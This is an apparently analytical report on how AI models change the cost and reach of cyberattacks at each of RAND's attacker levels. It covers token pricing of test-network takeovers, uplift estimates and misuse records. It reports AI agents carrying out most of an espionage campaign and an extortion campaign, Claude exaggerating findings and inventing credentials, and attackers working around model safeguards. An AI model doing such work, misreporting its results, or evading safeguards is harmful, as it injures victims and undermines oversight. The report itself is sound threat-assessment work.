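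A single price for a whole attack, such as $168, doesn't show which phase became cheap. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives some indication by scoring skills separately. On short, self-contained challenges, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every attempt at simulated network attacks and at finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 94% and 85% respectively for GPT-5.6 Sol. On challenges about evading detection, GPT-6 Astra scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%. Evading detection may therefore be the next bottleneck, and Zero Energy did little to test it because nobody was watching.

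### How many runs a budget buys

The table shows RAND's maximum budgets divided by the median cost of a Zero Energy run. This calculation assumes that the attacker spends the whole budget on tokens, pays the price AISI paid, and has unrestricted use of the model.

| Level | Maximum budget | Runs at $168 (GPT-6.2 Astra) | Runs at $429 (GPT-6 Astra) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | $1,000 | About 6 | About 2 |
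| OC2 | $10,000 | About 60 | About 23 |
| OC3 | $1 million | About 6,000 | About 2,300 |
| OC4 | $10 million | About 60,000 | About 23,000 |
| OC5 | $1 billion | About 6 million | About 2.3 million |

Budgeting from the median is slightly risky, because a few very long runs would pull the average above it, and a budget has to cover the average.

The first two rows also fit the time RAND allows. Six runs of 15.4 hours, one after another, take about four days, and sixty take about five and a half weeks. To complete 6,000 runs, the attacker would need to keep about 25 going at once for five months. Running that many at once is easy for a computer, but choosing thousands of targets and dealing with the results is much harder for the people involved.

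$1 million buys 6,000 attempts at a network like Zero Energy from a similar starting point, not 6,000 stolen models. An OC4 or OC5 operation against one well-guarded company gains little from thousands of further attempts if the first few alert the defender. The figures in the upper rows are more relevant to a gang that attacks many companies.

### What a gang's labour would cost

The cost of an AI-run attack can also be compared with the value of the human labour it would replace. RAND's OC3 reference team has ten people working for several months. If "several months" means three and each person works 160 hours a month, the team supplies 10 × 3 × 160 = 4,800 hours. That labour is worth $360,000 at an assumed $75 an hour (about $144,000 a year), or about $54,000 at the average wage in the leaked chats of the Conti ransomware gang.

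In AISI's figures for The Last Ones, an AI uses 30 million tokens to do 20 hours of expert work, or 1.5 million per expert hour. At that rate, the team's 4,800 hours would take 7.2 billion tokens, which would cost about $17,000 at $2.30 per million.

That figure relies on generous assumptions. It treats three months of work as 240 separate 20-hour tasks, each succeeding on the first attempt with the fewest tokens that have ever been enough. It also combines one model's price with a token count from tests of earlier models. If only 3 in 10 attempts succeeded, as with GPT-5.5, the cost would rise to about $55,000.

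Longer tasks cost even more. AISI compared token use with human working time on 78 hacking tasks and 211 software engineering tasks, and found that the two rise roughly in proportion, though its round figures show a steeper rise, from millions of tokens for an hour of human work to billions for a week. The team's 4,800 hours equal 120 working weeks, which would cost about $276,000 at a billion tokens per week.

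| How the 4,800 hours are priced | Cost |
|---|---|
| People at $75 an hour | $360,000 |
| People at Conti's average wage | $54,000 |
| AI, 20-hour tasks, all successful | $17,000 |
| AI, 20-hour tasks, 3 in 10 successful | $55,000 |
| AI, week-long tasks at a billion tokens each | $276,000 |

AI labour could be twenty times cheaper than American specialists or only a little cheaper, and it might not be cheaper than Conti's employees at all. The difference depends mostly on whether the attacker can divide the work into short pieces or must treat it as one long problem. A gang's work is probably somewhere in between, since its tasks depend on one another but rarely amount to a single week-long problem.

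The calculation also assumes that a model can do the kind of work involved in all 4,800 hours. AISI suspects that extra computing power helps most where a model can check its own results, for example by running code, and less where feedback is slow or unclear. Feedback is slow or unclear when a model tries to persuade an employee to take a bribe.

### How quickly the prices age

GPT-5.6 Sol could not solve Zero Energy. GPT-6 Astra solved it for $429, and GPT-6.2 Astra, released about two months later, solved it for $168, which is 61% less. Both Astra models cost between $10 and $11 per hour of running time, so almost all of the saving came from finishing sooner. This fits the launch announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, in which OpenAI promised better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens.

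Forecasts have also underestimated AI models. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and, according to Engadget, predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. AISI published the contrary result only eight months after a model first completed The Last Ones.

Tests on real software show the same trend. Irregular gave both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra 226 challenges against current commercial products, with no planted flaws. Sol solved 34 and Astra solved 86, and Astra's successful runs were much cheaper even at identical token prices. Neither model solved any challenge in the hardest group. AISI cautions that newer models do worse than their predecessors on 10% to 30% of its tasks, depending on the task set, so how the cost of one task has changed over time is a poor guide to how another's has.

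The measured speed of progress depends on the token budget. AISI tracks the length, in human working time, of the longest hacking tasks that models complete 80% of the time. For the leading models in July 2026, that length was about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. Over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. Extrapolating from tests with small token budgets therefore underestimates how fast costs fall.

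Open-weight models will probably make these prices available to attackers the leading companies would refuse. In July 2026, AISI found that the open-weight GLM-5.2 performed about as well on AISI's short hacking tasks as the best closed models released four months earlier. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, expects open models comparable to Astra during 2027, according to Help Net Security. He advised organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as likely out of date. Irregular recommends that evaluators publish token counts as well as dollar costs, so readers can update the costs.

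### Costs beyond the tokens

The costs reported in tests cover what the model provider charges, but an attacker has other expenses. A model needs software that lets it run commands, tracks its progress and restarts it when it stalls. Researchers build this software for their tests and leave it out of the reported cost. Kassianik and colleagues also excluded servers, storage and the time people spent reviewing results. Irregular points out that an unskilled attacker who cannot reproduce the researchers' setup will pay more per success, while an attacker who invests in better tools may pay less.

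Attackers also have to pay people to choose targets, judge whether the stolen files are worth anything, and handle negotiations or sales. Preparation includes renting servers that can't be traced back to the attacker. Some campaigns fail completely because the targets have nothing valuable or the tools never work, and income from the successful campaigns has to cover the cost of the failed ones.

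Adding these items gives a fuller formula:

**full cost per success = (tokens + access + labour per attempt) ÷ success rate + (preparation and failed campaigns ÷ number of successes)**

In the following example, only the token cost was measured. The access price is the top of the range for basic access, the $20,000 for preparation and failed campaigns matches Positive Technologies' earlier estimate of a ransomware novice's start-up costs, and the other figures are guesses.

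| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Tokens for one attempt | $168 |
| Basic access to the target | $500 |
| Two hours of a person's time at $75 | $150 |
| **One attempt** | **$818** |
| One success, if half the attempts succeed | $1,636 |
| Share of $20,000 in preparation and failed campaigns, over 20 successes | $1,000 |
| **Full cost of one success** | **$2,636** |

Tokens make up about 13% of the total. If they were free, the attack would still cost $2,300, so further falls in token prices would reduce the cost much less than a model that could gain access on its own or work without supervision. The tokens alone cost well under the OC1 maximum of $1,000, so an amateur could pay for them, but on these assumptions the whole attack needs an OC2 budget.

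## How much AI raises attackers at each level

An amateur can now afford the computing power an AI model needs to take over a test network, but experts set up those tests. Whether an amateur would get the same result depends on whether the model replaces expertise or only labour. People with no expertise stand to gain the most if the model replaces it. If the model only replaces labour, the gains go to people who already know what to do, and one skilled professional could do the work of a gang.

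### SaferAI's nine scenarios

SaferAI, a French non-profit that works on AI risk management, has made the fullest attempt to estimate uplift by level. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine scenarios, each pairing an attacker at one of RAND's levels with a type of target and a method of attack. SaferAI sells no security products, but some co-authors work for companies that do, including Cisco.

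For each scenario, they calculate the damage to expect in a year:

**expected damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success**

Suppose 200 gangs each make ten attempts a year, 5% of the attempts succeed, and each success does $500,000 of damage. The expected damage is $50 million a year. If AI raises each of these four factors by 20%, the damage more than doubles, to about $104 million. So the total uplift in a scenario can be large even if AI changes no single factor very much.

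The chance of success is also a product of several numbers. Murray and colleagues divide each attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' techniques under 14 goals, such as getting into a network or moving from one machine to another. They assume that the attacker must succeed at every step. Modest help with every step can therefore raise the overall chance more than a lot of help with one. For example, five steps with a 55% chance each give a 5% chance overall. If AI raises one step to 90%, the overall chance rises to about 8%, but if it raises all five to 65%, the overall chance rises to almost 12%.

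The researchers estimated the factors for three situations: attackers with no useful AI, attackers with the best AI of October 2025, and attackers with an AI that can solve even the hardest of a chosen set of hacking tasks. The tasks came from Cybench, a collection of competition puzzles, and BountyBench, which contains real flaws for which companies had offered rewards. In October 2025, the best reported scores were 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench. Current models are far stronger, so the third situation is probably closer to today's conditions than the second is.

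### Nine experts and their simulated colleagues

No data link a score on a hacking test to the number of gangs that will attack hospitals next year, so researchers have to estimate the link. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part in a Delphi study, in which experts make estimates separately, discuss their reasons and then revise the estimates. For each of 50 combinations of factor and task, every expert had to give a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and a confidence level.

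This took so much of the experts' time that they covered only one scenario, OC3 ransomware against small firms. For the others, the researchers simulated experts by giving an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, five descriptions of a cybersecurity specialist and asking it to answer as each one. A human expert then checked the answers for implausible values.

In the scenario both groups assessed, the simulated experts' probabilities were on average within 6% of the human experts'. But their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The human experts also expected a much larger increase in total risk, in some cases more than ten times the simulated experts' figure. Nobody can say which group was closer to the truth. The human experts made mistakes too. One gave an estimate with AI that was only a third of the figure without it, apparently because they overlooked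 that figure.

Any comparison between RAND's levels needs several scenarios, so it depends mostly on the simulated experts' estimates. If they underestimated the number of attackers more in some scenarios than in others, even the order of the results could be wrong.

### Who gained in the model

The table shows how the best AI of October 2025 changed the results, compared with attackers who had no useful AI.

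| Level | Attack | Total risk | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Redirecting a firm's invoice payments by deceptive email | Higher (the largest increase) | Higher |
| OC2 | Stealing data with purchased passwords and demanding money | Higher | No higher |
| OC2 | Stealing passwords and selling them to other criminals | Higher | Higher |
| OC3 | Flooding a company's online service with traffic | Higher | Higher |
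| OC3 | Ransomware against a small firm | Higher | Higher |
| OC3 | Ransomware against a large firm | Lower | Higher |
| OC4 | Sabotage of a smaller electricity company | Higher | Higher |
| OC4 | Sabotage of a larger electricity company | Higher | Higher |
| OC5 | Espionage against a weapons manufacturer | Lower | No higher |

Total risk rose in seven of the nine scenarios. Murray and colleagues had left out scenarios where they expected AI to make little difference, so the nine don't represent cyberattacks as a whole.

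Taken literally, the last row means the most capable states would do less damage with AI than without it. The simulated experts argued that AI tools might mislead skilled operators or slow them down, but that an OC5 team could limit such problems. A state could also stop using a tool it found unhelpful, so the risk seems unlikely to fall much.

Part of the fall comes from how the researchers calculated averages. For quantities, they added the lowest value, four times the most likely value and the highest value, then divided by six. Suppose the estimate without AI is most likely 10 attacks a year, but could be anywhere from 5 to 100. The average is about 24. A simulated expert then predicts that AI will raise the most likely number to 11, with a range of only 8 to 14. The average is now 11, so the expected number of attacks has fallen by more than half even though the expert predicted an increase.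 Murray and colleagues recognised that their simulated experts often gave ranges that were too narrow in this way.

In the study, neither weak nor strong attackers consistently gained more from AI. There is some sign that the least capable attackers gain more, because the number of attacks rose most in the OC1 scenario and in the OC2 scenario with purchased passwords. But the largest increase, in OC1, is also the one least connected to the test scores it is based on, because the OC1 attack depends mainly on deceiving people by email and neither Cybench nor BountyBench tests deception.

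The choice of measure also affects which attackers seem to gain most from AI. SaferAI reports uplift as a multiple of the risk without AI, which can make a small gain from a low starting point look very large. The next table illustrates this with invented chances of success against a well-defended company.

| Attacker | Without AI | With AI | Multiple | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur | 0.5% | 5% | 10 times | 4.5 percentage points |
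| State team | 40% | 70% | 1.75 times | 30 percentage points |

The amateur gains more by the first measure and the state gains more by the second. The state's gain matters more to a company that expects one attack from each, but only the amateurs' gain matters if the company expects hundreds of amateurs and no states.

### Larger victims

An attacker who gains from AI may attack the same kind of victim more often or move on to larger and better-defended ones. Murray and colleagues call the second "target uplift" and include two pairs of scenarios to look for it.

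In the first pair, OC3 gangs attack either a small firm with up to 250 employees or a large one with revenue of $250 million to $1 billion. AI increased the number of gangs attacking small firms but hardly changed the number attacking large ones. Successful attacks also rose strongly for small firms but only modestly for large ones. On these estimates, ransomware gangs use AI to extort more small firms rather than to move up to larger ones.

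The results for OC4 attacks on electricity companies are harder to interpret. The number of groups attacking the larger company (7 to 9 million customers) rose faster than the number attacking the smaller one (about 500,000). Most of this change came with the more capable AI of the third situation. But the number of successful attacks on the larger company rose less. AI may therefore lead more groups to try a difficult target before it makes them good at attacking it.

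### What AI does for a ransomware gang

Several of the nine human experts doubted that a lack of technical skill is what keeps people out of the ransomware business. Newcomers often work as affiliates of an established gang, and one such gang, LockBit, demanded a deposit of one bitcoin before accepting them. Other experts thought newcomers could work alone with old ransomware code and an AI model. But victims pay only if they believe a gang's threats, and they may not believe a gang nobody has heard of.

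The experts agreed that AI could save a gang much of the time it spends finding flaws and writing tools. They were less sure that the gang would use this time for more attacks, because more attacks attract more police attention.

The experts also discussed whether AI would help weak OC3 gangs more than strong ones. Even if it does, the effect on the total number of successful attacks may be small. According to a figure raised in the discussion, eight brokers place 80% of all advertisements for access to breached networks, and the experts thought ransomware was probably just as concentrated. If strong gangs make 80% of all attempts, all gangs start with the same success rate, and AI doubles that rate for weak gangs only, the total rises by 20%. A much larger increase would require many new gangs to form, or the strong ones to improve too.

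### How far to trust the estimates

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They published the numbers so that other experts could see precisely where they disagree. They also assumed that every attacker has full use of the AI, without safeguards, and that defenders don't improve their defences in response. Both assumptions raise the estimates.

SaferAI's levels also differ from RAND's, despite sharing the same names. RAND grades operations, but Murray and colleagues grade the people behind them, so an OC3 actor runs operations up to OC3. Their OC2 scenarios involve one to three people, while RAND assumes one. For OC3 ransomware, they describe about ten people with "resources of around $1m", whereas RAND allows up to $1 million for a single operation.

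The difference in money matters because SaferAI's calculation covers a whole year of attacks. A gang with $1 million in total that attacks 20 companies can spend $50,000 on each, a twentieth of RAND's maximum for one operation. RAND's experts had the full $1 million in mind when they gave an OC3 operation a high chance of finding and using a zero-day. A risk modeller who applied SaferAI's uplift to RAND's scores would be combining estimates for gangs with different budgets per attack.

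### What banned accounts show

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, can see what some attackers ask an AI to do. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched 13,873 observed actions to the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue, which SaferAI also used.

Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that the least skilled attackers used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. The number of techniques an attacker uses is therefore a poor indicator of skill. Guru and colleagues think using 16 techniques might have indicated a mature, well-resourced operation five years ago, but they give no figures from that time, so the study can't show how much the gap has narrowed.

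A count of techniques also doesn't measure quality. Two people who ask Claude to help write malware count as using the same technique, even if one wants a copy of an old tool and the other wants something that no security product will recognise. Claude itself graded each attacker's skill from their requests and tools, so a skilled attacker who asked simple questions might have received a low grade.

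Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, with up to 35 points for the attacker, including their intent and skill, up to 35 for how much the AI could contribute to the harm, and up to 30 for the actual or possible consequences. The share of accounts with a medium score or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second.

This increase is probably real to some extent, but it does not measure uplift. To measure uplift, Anthropic would need to know what the same people could have done without Claude. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise. The AI models also improved during the year, which could have raised the second part of the score even if attackers asked for the same things. Guru and colleagues also state that a high score does not predict a successful attack.

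The study gives better evidence about the kind of help attackers wanted. Most used Claude to prepare for attacks, and 560 of the 832 used it to write malware. Only 54 used it for lateral movement, or moving from one machine to another inside a network. Those 54 had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all attackers in the study. Some of that difference exists because the scoring gives extra weight to such activities. But Guru and colleagues also saw more attackers of low and moderate skill using Claude inside live networks in the second half of the year. Before AI, this work usually required someone who knew how to do it.

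Skill correlated only weakly (0.28) with the rest of the risk score, so differences in skill account for about 8% of the variation. A low-skilled attacker could therefore score nearly as high as an expert, at least among the attackers Anthropic caught.

The attackers Anthropic didn't catch may be quite different from those it did. A careful intelligence agency might avoid American AI services. According to ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*, Britain's NCSC has observed Russian hackers retraining open-source models for their own purposes. Anthropic would never see that activity. The 832 accounts probably include too few of the most capable attackers and of those good at hiding.

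### Two campaigns from 2025

In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code, its programming assistant, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and threaten to publish it. The victims included health care providers and emergency services, and some demands exceeded $500,000. Anthropic thought that such a campaign would have needed a team without AI.

The campaign had enough victims that it could belong at OC3 on RAND's scale, even if the attacker had only the staff and budget of an OC2 professional. The case is less useful for judging whether AI replaces expertise, because an attacker who could direct an AI agent through 17 intrusions may already have been a capable hacker.

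In November 2025, Anthropic described an espionage campaign against about thirty targets, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. People stepped in only at a few important points, and few of the attacks succeeded. Guru and colleagues describe how the AI looked for internal systems, used stolen credentials to move further into the network, and adapted to unexpected equipment. A person directed the final download of the stolen data.

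If people did only the remaining 10–20% of the work, the same staff could run five to ten times as many operations, provided that their time was the only limit. A single operation would need one or two people instead of the ten in RAND's OC3 team, and 10 to 20 instead of the 100 in its OC4 team.

The human share of the operation included choosing the targets, deciding what to steal, and building the software that let Claude run hacking tools and carry results from one stage of the attack to the next, so an analyst can't conclude that the operation needed only 10–20% of the expertise. Anthropic also reported that Claude sometimes exaggerated its findings or invented credentials. A novice who didn't check for such errors, as a professional would, might waste days.

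The campaign used 30 techniques and received the maximum risk score of 100. Dozens of medium-risk accounts in Anthropic's study used about as many techniques, and several low-risk accounts used more. Guru and colleagues attribute the campaign's higher score to the software around the model, which let the AI link the stages of an attack with little human involvement.

That software took skill to build but may take much less to use, like the published scripts that smartcard testers have to allow for. If a state's software leaked, or a criminal sold something like it, many amateurs could benefit from expertise they don't have. The gap between the state group and the low-skilled accounts could then shrink quickly, even if AI models didn't improve any further.

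### Do low-skilled attackers now match states?

Threat analysts at Google and at Palo Alto Networks, an American security company, have claimed that AI now lets low-skilled attackers match states. Both companies sell security products, and customers who believe this claim will probably buy more of them. The companies also investigate many intrusions that outsiders never hear about, so their opinion deserves some weight, though it would deserve more if organisations with other interests agreed.

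| Source | What it sells | View of low-skilled attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Google's threat analysts | Security products and services, among much else | They can match states |
| Palo Alto Networks | Security products and services | They can match states |
| Anthropic | AI models, which defenders also use | They can do work that used to require technical knowledge |
| Murray and colleagues | None at SaferAI; some co-authors work for security companies | They do not consistently gain more than strong attackers |
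| NCSC | No commercial security products | They have more reach, but states remain the greatest threat |

The NCSC is part of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence service, so it can draw on secret intelligence as well as reports from victims. It also has an interest in the subject, because it wants British companies to spend more on security. Late in 2026, it published *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, a forecast to 2028. Its annual review, published on 3 November, also looks ahead to 2028.

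The NCSC judged in the review that state-sponsored attackers were highly likely to remain the greatest threat, ITPro reports. In British intelligence assessments, "highly likely" means a probability of roughly 80% to 90%. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said China was best placed to use AI against Britain's critical infrastructure, according to The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*. States already account for 75% of cyberattacks on that infrastructure, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*.

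The NCSC does expect criminals to gain from AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Chief Warns of AI Ransomware Threat to UK Critical Infrastructure* reports that the NCSC thinks it highly likely that criminals will use AI-powered malware against power stations, airports or hospitals by 2028. Horne also warned of an unprecedented rise in the number of incidents, which he expected to come from old weaknesses that attackers can now find and exploit on a much larger scale, rather than from new methods of attack.

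The review's figures on past incidents fit that expectation. ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* reports that 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four familiar ways: phishing, misuse of valid accounts, attacks on public-facing applications, or attacks on remote access services. None of these requires the resources of a state, and AI can make all of them cheaper.

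Part of the disagreement is about what it means to match a state. Suppose a hospital has not updated its servers for three years. A state could break in easily, and so could an amateur with a good AI model, so the amateur matches the state against this target. Against a weapons manufacturer with several layers of defence and people watching for intruders, the state can keep trying for years, and it has spies and legal powers that an AI model does not give the amateur. The companies' claim is plausible for the hospital, but the public evidence does not support it for the weapons manufacturer.

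States can use AI too. If a model makes an amateur as good as last year's professional but also improves the state's professionals, the amateur has improved greatly without catching up. The hospital is in more danger whether or not the amateur catches up, so the NCSC can reasonably warn of many more incidents while still ranking states first.

The NCSC's view has changed as the models have improved. In January 2024, it expected AI to help some kinds of attacker more than others, with the most advanced uses limited to groups with good training data, which favoured states. In 2025, it expected AI tools to spread to more attackers, but thought advanced operations would still need skilled people until 2027. In December 2026, it published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, in the same week that AISI published its Zero Energy results.

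The 2025 forecast now looks too cautious. A real attack on an alert defender may still require a human expert, but OpenAI's models needed no expert guidance inside the test network. The annual review appeared a month before AISI's results, so it may also underestimate what a low-skilled attacker can do with the latest models. But most amateurs will have to get around the models' safeguards or wait for an open-weight model of similar ability.

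### Novices in a laboratory

An AI model can type hacking commands itself, but a person has to carry out the biology experiments it explains. Researchers have therefore tested novices both at a computer and in a laboratory, and the two settings produced very different results.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices who could use AI models with novices who had only the internet, on computer-based tests of biological knowledge and problem-solving. The novices with AI were about four times as accurate. They also outperformed experts on three of the four sets of tasks that had expert results for comparison. The AI models often did better still when they worked alone, so on these tasks the novices contributed little or even reduced accuracy.

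*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Half could use AI models from mid-2025, and the other half had only the internet. The main outcome was completion of a core set of laboratory tasks, which four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) achieved. The difference was not statistically significant.

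With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The results are consistent with AI cutting the completion rate by about three quarters, nearly tripling it, or anything in between. The novices with AI also did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was significant either. When the researchers combined the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Even the top of that range is well below the fourfold improvement at the computer.

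One possible reason for the difference is tacit knowledge, which comes only with practice. A beginner may read in a bread recipe that the dough should be kneaded until it feels elastic, but not know how elastic dough feels. An experienced baker knows at once, but probably couldn't explain it much better than the recipe does. Laboratory work often requires this kind of knowledge, for example to judge by eye whether a dish of cells is healthy.

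An AI model has learned mainly from written material, which leaves out much of this knowledge. It can still help a beginner who describes a problem well, but beginners often don't know which details to mention, or that anything has gone wrong. When a command fails on a computer, the model can read the error message, but it has no information about cells dying in a dish unless the beginner notices the problem and reports it.

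Other explanations are possible. The participants may have needed more time or not known how to get the best answers from the models. The models are also more than a year old, and newer ones may coach beginners better, for instance by examining photographs of a failed experiment. Hong and colleagues' result is therefore good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn novices into competent laboratory workers, but weaker evidence about today's models.

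If tacit knowledge is the main obstacle, trained biologists may gain more from AI than novices do. They already have the practical skills, so a model could provide most of what they lack by supplying specialist knowledge from outside their field. This would reverse the pattern in computer-based tasks, where novices with AI outperformed the experts. The laboratory trial could not test this because all its participants were novices.

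## What a budget cannot buy, and what a level then means

The novices in the laboratory trial lacked practical skill, and more computing power would not have given it to them. Computing power also would not provide some of the advantages in RAND's definitions of OC4 and OC5, such as legal cover, intercepted communications and access built up over decades. If attackers can't buy these advantages, converting a level into dollars or tokens leaves out part of what makes the level dangerous.

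### Inputs that are not for sale

Legal cover means that a government permits an operation and protects the people who run it. Nobody sells this openly, although some governments tolerate criminals who are useful to them. Its value depends on where the target is. Nevo and colleagues mostly assumed that a foreign state was trying to steal a model in secret. They warned that protection would be much harder for companies in countries whose intelligence services use state power at home. Such a service may be able to send officers to a domestic company instead of hacking it.

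The experts' scores, from 1 (least likely to succeed) to 5, give a rough idea of what else a gang lacks.

| Method | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bribing an employee | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Extortion | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Direct physical access to sensitive systems | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Eavesdropping and wiretaps | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Having many zero-days available at once | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Reaching a network with no outside connection | 2 | 2 | 4 |
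| Getting a trained agent hired | 1 | 3 | 5 |

The first two rows show that a gang can often recruit an insider with money or threats, so insiders do not belong on a list of things that no OC3 budget can buy. But planting an employee may take longer than the several months of an OC3 operation, because someone has to find a suitable person, prepare them and wait for the company to hire them. The gap is equally large for wiretaps, probably because states can make telephone companies cooperate.

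These scores do not prove that more money would fail. OC4 teams have more people, more time and state powers as well as a larger budget, and nobody asked the experts about a gang with $10 million.

Physical access can be difficult even when the equipment is cheap. Nevo and colleagues mention a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a computer. An amateur with an OC1 budget could buy five, but somebody still has to plug one into the target computer. The experts gave amateurs and lone professionals a score of 2 for planting portable devices, and gangs a 4.

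Other inputs take time, and money can't speed them up. In the XZ Utils case, an attacker spent years gaining the trust of a volunteer programmer before inserting malicious code into software used on millions of computers. An AI model could perhaps build hundreds of such relationships at once, but each would still take years if people only trust contributors with a long record.

Sabotaging industrial equipment may also require physical tests. The creators of Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian centrifuges, reportedly had to obtain sample equipment to test it on. Attackers who later broke into the safety system of a Saudi petrochemical plant accidentally shut the plant down twice, which led to their discovery. A language model can write the code for such an attack, but finding out how a particular machine reacts requires access to one.

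Attackers can reach many targets without any of this. In a 2024 survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, only 16% of organisations had isolated their industrial control or safety systems from outside networks. An attacker could at least try to break into most of the others remotely.

### Adding inputs up or taking the scarcest

Missing access matters if other resources cannot make up for it. Suppose an attacker has as much computing power as anyone could use, strong technical skill that comes mostly from an AI model, and no access through people, buildings or governments. An analyst rates each input from 1 to 5 by finding the RAND level whose team has about that much of it. The attacker gets 5 for computing power, 4 for skill and 1 for access.

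In a weighted sum, a surplus of one input makes up for a shortage of another:

**capacity = (w₁ × computing power) + (w₂ × skill) + (w₃ × access)**

The weights add up to 1. With equal weights, the attacker scores (5 + 4 + 1) ÷ 3 = 3.3, or roughly OC3. In a minimum model, the scarcest input sets the limit:

**capacity = the lowest of computing power, skill and access**

This gives 1, or OC1. The method that earlier put the cult Aum Shinrikyo at OC5 in effect takes the highest rating, so it puts this attacker at OC5 too. The same attacker could therefore be at OC1, OC3 or OC5, depending only on how the ratings are combined.

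Security testers calculate their point scores by addition, which works reasonably well for a lock that either patience or skill can defeat. But the result depends on how the inputs are weighted. If access counts for 60% and the other inputs for 20% each, the attacker's score falls from 3.3 to 2.4. If the rating for computing power had no upper limit, the sum would also imply that enough tokens can open a locked vault.

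The minimum model is too strict. RAND's outside teams at OC1 to OC3 all start without access, so they would all get the lowest rating under this model. Yet the experts thought an OC3 team had a better than 80% chance of deceiving an employee.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest a way to combine the two ideas, although they did not propose a formula. They note that different methods of attack can each lead to a compromise, and that real campaigns usually chain several methods together. Within one chain, the attacker needs every input, so the scarcest sets the limit. But the attacker can choose between chains and needs only one that works. An analyst can therefore find the weakest input in each chain, then judge the attacker by the chain whose weakest input is strongest.

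| Target | Route through software | Route through people or buildings | Attacker's capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server connected to the internet | 4, limited by skill | 1, limited by access | 4 |
| Isolated network | No such route | 1, limited by access | 1 |

The attacker is close to a state team against the server and no better than an amateur against the isolated network.

Most targets fall between these two, and probabilities describe them better. Suppose a software attack on a company succeeds 60% of the time, while an attack through people succeeds 10% of the time for an attacker without access and 50% of the time for a state with agents in place. The company then improves its software until software attacks succeed only 5% of the time. If the two routes are independent, the chances that at least one succeeds are as follows.

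| Company's software | Attacker without access | State with access | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 64% | 80% | 16 percentage points |
| Strong | 14.5% | 52.5% | 38 percentage points |

Access matters more than twice as much after the improvement. An estimate based on money and computing power may be good enough for an ordinary company with old software. It would be badly wrong for an AI developer that has already fixed most of its software flaws, because the remaining danger comes largely from attackers who have help from insiders.

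### When the best models are not on sale

Converting a budget into tokens also assumes that somebody will sell them to the attacker. The AI model that took over a hardened test network for $168 had its safeguards switched off. The same model may refuse to help a criminal who opens an ordinary account.

Some models are not available to customers. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI had internal models far more powerful than their public ones. An attacker could use such a model only by stealing it or working with someone who already has access, so its price per token is irrelevant to nearly everyone.

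Governments have more options. The NCSC predicted in 2025 that only highly capable states would have the resources to build their own offensive AI models by 2027, according to ITPro's *AI-enabled cyber attacks exacerbated by digital divide in UK*. It expected most other attackers to use existing models. Even a leading intelligence agency probably can't train a general-purpose model as good as the best commercial ones. But it can ask AI companies in its own country for a model without the usual restrictions, or try to steal a model from a company abroad.

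Everyone else can wait for an open-weight model. Sebastian Raschka used general benchmark scores in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) to calculate that the best of these, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models. Epoch AI, a research group, found a gap of six to seven months for hacking skills in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). Epoch AI's figure is the better guide here. Both figures leave out unreleased models, so the gap to the strongest models in existence is larger.

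If the gap stays the same, open-weight models as good at hacking as the Astra models of autumn 2026 should appear in the spring or early summer of 2027. An attacker with $1 million can buy a hundred times as many tokens as one with $10,000, but until then both have to use the same weaker open-weight model unless they can get around a company's safeguards. The larger budget helps them do that only if it pays for people who know how.

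### Running a model for months

An open-weight model is free to download, but running it takes hardware. A system that could run an OC3-grade campaign without human help might need 50 to 200 H100s, a common type of Nvidia AI chip, because many copies of a large model would be working at once. No description of such a system is detailed enough to check this range. The table assumes that the attacker rents each chip for $2.50 an hour and keeps it running for 150 days.

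| Chips | Cost of 150 days | Level by budget |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | $450,000 | OC3 |
| 100 | $900,000 | OC3 |
| 200 | $1.8 million | OC4 |

These costs are thousands of times higher than $168 because they cover a private system that runs around the clock for five months. The test run lasted 15 hours and used a provider's shared hardware. An attacker who needs only occasional help from a model would pay much less than the amounts in the table.

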